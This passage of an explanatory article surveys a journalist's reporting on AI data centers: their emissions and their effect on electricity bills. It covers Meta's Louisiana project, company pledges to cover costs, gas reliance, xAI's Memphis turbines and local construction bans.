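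The sites used between 68 and 99 terawatt-hours, with a central estimate of 82, or about 1.8 percent of American electricity. The 4 percent Calma gave on Decoder covered data centers of every size, so the two figures don't conflict. Fossil fuels supplied 54 percent of the sites' power, and emissions came to about 25.7 million tons, with a range of 21 to 31 million. The last peer-reviewed estimate, from 2018 data, was 10.5 million tons.

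Denmark is a fair comparison because it emits about as much. Borenstein and McDermott (2026), in *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution*, quote Dominici as equating the emissions with those of "an entire state like Michigan", but Michigan emits several times more. In her own account, Dominici uses the Michigan comparison for electricity, and only for the upper estimate.

The researchers had no meter readings, so the total could be too high or too low, but it doesn't look inflated. Google alone reported 11.7 million tons of location-based emissions from electricity and other purchased energy in North America in 2025, nearly half the study's figure for all 403 sites. Google's number includes offices and smaller sites, and its reporting period overlaps the study's by only four months. Still, the comparison supports Dominici's warning that the footprint could already be substantially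 larger.

A data center's carbon emissions depend heavily on its location. The same amount of power caused over twice as much carbon dioxide in Wyoming as in Oregon. Virginia had 142 of the 403 sites and used about 21 terawatt-hours, a quarter of the total.

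## Reporting on electricity bills and communities near data centers

Data centers have also helped make electricity prices an election issue in Virginia. Abigail Spanberger won the governor's race there in November 2025 after campaigning on high costs. Over the following months, Calma wrote mainly about who pays for the power AI uses.

### How a data center changes other people's bills

A new data center can raise electricity prices in two main ways, as the AI company Anthropic explains in its promise to limit the effect. First, connecting one to the grid often takes new transmission lines and substations, and a very large one may need new power plants. Utilities normally recover these costs from all their customers. Second, the data center competes for existing supply. In a wholesale market, the most expensive plant running usually sets the price, so demand that brings a costlier plant into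 use raises the price for every buyer. A small buyer can also lose its supplier. According to a post on Calma's author page, NV Energy decided to stop selling power to a utility with 49,000 customers around Lake Tahoe, as requests from data centers tripled NV Energy's forecast of peak demand.

A data center can lower bills too. A Google spokesperson argued in January 2026 that steady long-term demand can pay for investment "in a way that helps all consumers" (Fortune, 2026). Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, which is 10 cents of fixed cost per kilowatt-hour. A data center then buys another 5 billion kilowatt-hours. If serving it adds $300 million a year in plants and lines, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls to 8.7 cents for everyone ($1.3 billion/15 billion). If serving it adds $700 million, the figure rises to 11.3 cents. The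 break-even point is $500 million, or 10 cents for each kilowatt-hour the data center buys. Above that point, charging the data center a separate, higher rate can protect other customers, but it doesn't address wholesale prices.

Estimates of the overall effect on bills are rough. Boak (2026), in *Trump expands pledge aimed at shielding consumers from energy cost hikes*, cites an estimate by the consulting firm ICF that growing electricity demand could raise monthly bills by 15 to 40 percent by 2030. Data centers account for a large part of that growth, but not all of it.

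Bloomberg found that wholesale electricity near data centers cost as much as 267 percent more than five years earlier. Calma reported this in a short post on The Verge's *All the latest updates on AI data centers*. Her first sentence refers only to "electricity costs", and her second specifies "wholesale". Wholesale power is only part of a household bill, and 267 percent is the top of the range. The comparison also starts in 2020, when the pandemic had depressed demand. The environmental group Sierra Club's *In Rural Louisiana, Meta's New Data Center Promises Growth* claimed, based on the same finding, that power bills had more than doubled, which doesn't follow.

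### An ice storm near Meta's Louisiana site

Calma's fullest article on these questions is *How an 'icepocalypse' raises more questions about Meta's biggest data center project* (11 February 2026). In it, she returns to Entergy, the utility in "Power Shift". Entergy was building three gas plants to supply a $27 billion data center that Meta was building in Richland Parish, a farming area in northern Louisiana. The data center was expected to use three times as much electricity a year as New Orleans.

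Donna Collins lives about 20 miles from the site, in a house that has been in her family for five generations. She told Calma that the power already goes out in remote areas "when the wind blows". She also worried about water, property values and taxes, and other residents expected higher rents. She wasn't against the project itself, and hoped Meta would keep its promises on training and local hiring. Her nephew, a farmer, was already working on the construction site.

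The storm arrived on 24 January, and ice built up on trees and power lines. Entergy took until 5 February to restore power to almost 130,000 customers. Collins, whose home gets its electricity from a cooperative, had no power for four days.

Calma writes that it was too soon for the data center or its gas plants to have affected the grid. Meta doesn't expect to finish until 2030. A fallen line also cuts off a house no matter how much power the plants can generate. The outages showed how fragile the region's grid already was, but they are not evidence about the data center. The headline is accurate, but someone who reads only the headline may well assume the outages and the data center are connected.

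The Alliance for Affordable Energy, a consumer group, and the Union of Concerned Scientists told regulators that Entergy's study of grid stability was inadequate. They wanted Entergy to examine more thoroughly what would happen if a major line or power plant failed while the data center was running, since Louisiana's storms have caused such failures before.

Meta's spokesperson told Calma that the company's payments would cut other customers' charges for grid upgrades and storms by about 10 percent, saving them $650 million over 15 years. Entergy, which made the projection, didn't respond to her questions, though it had given her the 10 percent figure for an earlier article. The savings come to about $43 million a year, or only about $40 a year for each of Entergy Louisiana's roughly 1.1 million customers, and the 10 percent applies to those charges, not the whole bill.

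Logan Burke, who runs the Alliance for Affordable Energy, was worried about other costs. Meta had agreed to cover the capital costs of the three plants for 15 years, but she said this left out other expenses, such as upgrades to transmission lines. The plants would also burn a lot of gas, which could raise its price for people who heat their homes with it. Burke and Meta could both be right, since customers might pay less towards storm repairs and more for fuel. Gas plants also commonly run for 30 years or more, so if Meta leaves after 15, someone else will have to pay the remaining costs.

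In March, Meta agreed to pay for seven more gas plants for the project, which would bring the total to ten. In July, it announced that the site would expand to 5 gigawatts and cost more than $50 billion, as Fortune (2026) reported. Running at full power all year, the site would use about 44 terawatt-hours, slightly more than all the electricity Google used in 2025.

Local businesses have had mixed results so far. In March, Fortune (2026) described a family whose food business had picked up about ten catering jobs in a month because of the construction, and a couple who had put more than $40,000 of their savings into a food truck and fared very differently. Calma's article has little on gains like the family's, apart from Collins's nephew.

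### Promises to pay

On the same day as the Louisiana article, Calma published *Anthropic says it'll try to keep its data centers from raising electricity costs*. Anthropic had promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, through higher monthly charges, and to help bring new power sources online. It also said it was willing to use less electricity when demand peaks. Calma pointed out that Anthropic had a $50 billion plan for data centers in New York and Texas but hadn't disclosed any agreements with energy companies to carry out these commitments.

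Her short article leaves out the most unusual part of Anthropic's promise, which was to work with utilities and outside experts to "estimate and cover demand-driven price effects" where new power isn't yet available. The programmer and blogger Willison quotes this passage in *Covering electricity price increases from our data centers*. It addresses higher wholesale prices, which paying for lines and substations doesn't solve. This part of the promise is also the hardest to check, because someone has to estimate what electricity would have cost without the data center.

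Two weeks later, President Trump announced a similar promise from the whole industry in his State of the Union address. In *Trump claims tech companies will sign deals next week* (25 February 2026), Calma wrote that there were very few details and no indication of how anyone would hold the companies to it. She explained that the companies would need to sign contracts with utilities and grid operators, or local regulators would have to set new rules.

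Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House on 4 March. Ratepayers are the households and businesses that pay a utility for electricity. The terms appear in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). The companies agreed to "build, bring, or buy" new generation for their data centers and to cover the full cost of the power lines and other upgrades those centers require. They also promised to negotiate separate electricity rates and to pay those rates whether or not they use the power, to make backup generators available in emergencies, and to hire locally.

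The promise to pay for unused power is valuable because it protects other customers if a data center closes early or never grows as large as planned. The promise of new generation is harder to keep on time. Calma had noted in February that gas turbines were in short supply and that new types of reactor were unlikely before the 2030s. Until new plants open, data centers on the grid will compete for existing power.

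In her report on the signing, *Seven tech giants signed Trump's pledge to keep electricity costs from spiking*, Calma quoted Trump's remark that the companies "need some PR help". Experts shared her concerns about enforcement. They said the deal was probably not enforceable at the federal level because states mostly regulate electricity, according to OPB's *Trump says deal on data centers will lower electricity prices* (2026). Lena Moffitt of the environmental group Evergreen Action objected that ratepayers couldn't verify whether the companies kept their word. The power industry's main lobbying group welcomed the pledge.

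On 26 March, Calma's colleague Stevie Bonifield reported that Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had asked the Energy Information Administration to make data centers disclose their energy use every year, partly to check on the seven companies. The agency had announced a voluntary pilot program the day before.

On 23 July, Trump extended the pledge to nearly 200 more parties, including utilities, developers and 23 Republican governors. It remained nonbinding, and Boak wrote that the original version had done little to reassure voters. Most binding rules have come from the states. Florida passed a law in May that its governor said would stop utilities from passing data centers' energy costs on to households and small businesses. Dozens of legislatures and utility commissions have moved to make data centers pay for the power plants and lines they need. In Congress,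 a House committee has approved a bipartisan bill on the cost of grid upgrades. But in California, the industry opposes legislation to protect customers from these price increases. Matthew Freedman, a lawyer for a consumer group there, complained that some of the opponents had signed the pledge.

### Gas and the war with Iran

Technology companies had hoped to get much of their new electricity from nuclear power, which emits no carbon dioxide as it runs. Calma covered this in *Big Tech has cozied up to nuclear energy* (October 2024), about Amazon's and Microsoft's deals with American nuclear plants, and in *Meta turns to nuclear energy for its AI ambitions* (December 2024). By early 2026 she was writing more about gas. *It's a new heyday for gas thanks to data centers* (29 January 2026) cited figures from the nonprofit Global Energy Monitor showing that gas-fired capacity in development worldwide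 had grown by 31 percent in 2025. Almost a quarter of the increase was in the United States, and more than a third of the American share would directly power data centers. American data centers therefore account directly for about a twelfth of the global increase, though they also add to demand for gas plants that supply the wider grid. Developers may never build some of these projects.

Relying more on gas leaves electricity prices more exposed to events abroad. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Calma interviewed Reed Blakemore, an energy analyst at the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, for *How the spiraling Iran conflict could affect data centers and electricity costs* (10 March 2026). The war had nearly stopped shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carried a fifth of the world's trade in petroleum and liquefied natural gas.

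The United States produces its own gas, so Blakemore expected only a slow, indirect effect. Higher prices overseas would encourage American companies to export more gas, leaving less at home. Over months rather than weeks, this would raise the domestic price of gas and eventually of electricity. He didn't think this would do much direct harm to data centers, because electricity is a fairly small part of what they cost to build and run. Households would feel the increase more, and many would blame the data centers.

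Epoch AI, a research group, later found that American gas prices had stayed stable. Export terminals were already running at capacity before the war, so foreign buyers couldn't buy more American gas in the short run. Blakemore had said the effect would depend on how long the conflict lasted, and he could still prove right if new terminals open. But the interview doesn't mention the limit on exports, which a second analyst might have raised. Calma also doesn't challenge his closing claim that data centers are making consumers' bills "much more expensive", which is stronger than the evidence on prices supports.

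### Turbines in Memphis

Some data centers burn gas on site, exposing neighbors to the exhaust. Calma's *Tech companies 'be on alert,' NAACP says with new guiding principles for data centers* (September 2025) discusses a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, run by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The site is near Boxtown, a predominantly Black community where the risk of cancer was already four times the national average. Aerial images showed 35 gas turbines there. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, alleged that xAI was running the turbines without a proper permit and threatened to sue. The county health department then granted a permit for 15 turbines.

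University of Tennessee researchers found that peak levels of nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant from burning fuel, had risen by 79 percent around the data center since it opened in 2024. There are other industrial sites nearby, including a gas plant, so the increase doesn't show how much the turbines contributed.

The NAACP gave The Verge exclusive access to its new principles for communities facing data center projects. The NAACP wanted companies to disclose their water use, energy use, emissions and subsidies as soon as they propose a data center, and to make their promises legally binding. The Climate Justice Alliance, which Calma had interviewed about the Green New Deal in 2019, helped write the principles. Most of the account comes from advocates, as in some of her Grist stories, though she asked xAI and the health department for comment.

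The NAACP filed the lawsuit in April 2026, over a different site. The complaint concerns 27 turbines in Mississippi that power xAI's second, larger data center (Marshall, 2026, *NAACP sues Musk's xAI over data center pollution*). By June, the Justice Department was trying to have the case dismissed, arguing that xAI's chatbot, Grok, supports military operations, according to The Verge.

### Local opposition and construction bans

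Calma described the wider resistance in *Communities are rising up against data centers — and winning* (December 2025). The research firm Data Center Watch counted 20 projects, worth $98 billion, that developers canceled or delayed after local opposition in the second quarter of 2025, compared with 16 in the previous two and a quarter years. "Winning" overstates this result, since about three-quarters of the money was in projects that were delayed, not canceled. Calma also explains that opposition grew partly because developers proposed more data centers. Opponents won a clear victory that September, after the period counted, when Google dropped its plans for a data center in Franklin Township, Indiana.

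On 27 March 2026, The Verge opened a running page called *The latest in data centers, AI, and energy* under the names of its staff and Calma. The page, which was later retitled, collects articles and short posts on power grids, bills, pollution and nearby communities. In early April it listed 23 articles, at least nine of them by Calma. Her colleagues wrote many of the later ones. By mid-June, these included Lauren Feiner's report on New York's legislature passing a one-year ban on large new data centers, Emma Roth's coverage of a 40,000-acre project in Utah, and Hayden Field's article about Amazon engineers who said the company had retaliated against them for supporting limits in Seattle.

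According to the page, over 70 percent of Americans in a Gallup survey also opposed building AI data centers in their area. Some governments have acted on that opposition. Seattle's city council passed a one-year moratorium on new data centers in June 2026, and a Texas county paused construction in its rural areas for a year, according to The Verge. By late July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had signed an order banning construction of large data centers in the state for a year, Boak reported.

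These measures are temporary, and New York's lawmakers said theirs was meant to give policymakers time to study the effects on the environment and energy prices. A local ban spares a town some of the harms in Calma's reporting, including a data center's turbines, noise and demand for water. But the town's residents may still pay more for electricity if the developer builds in the next county on the same grid.
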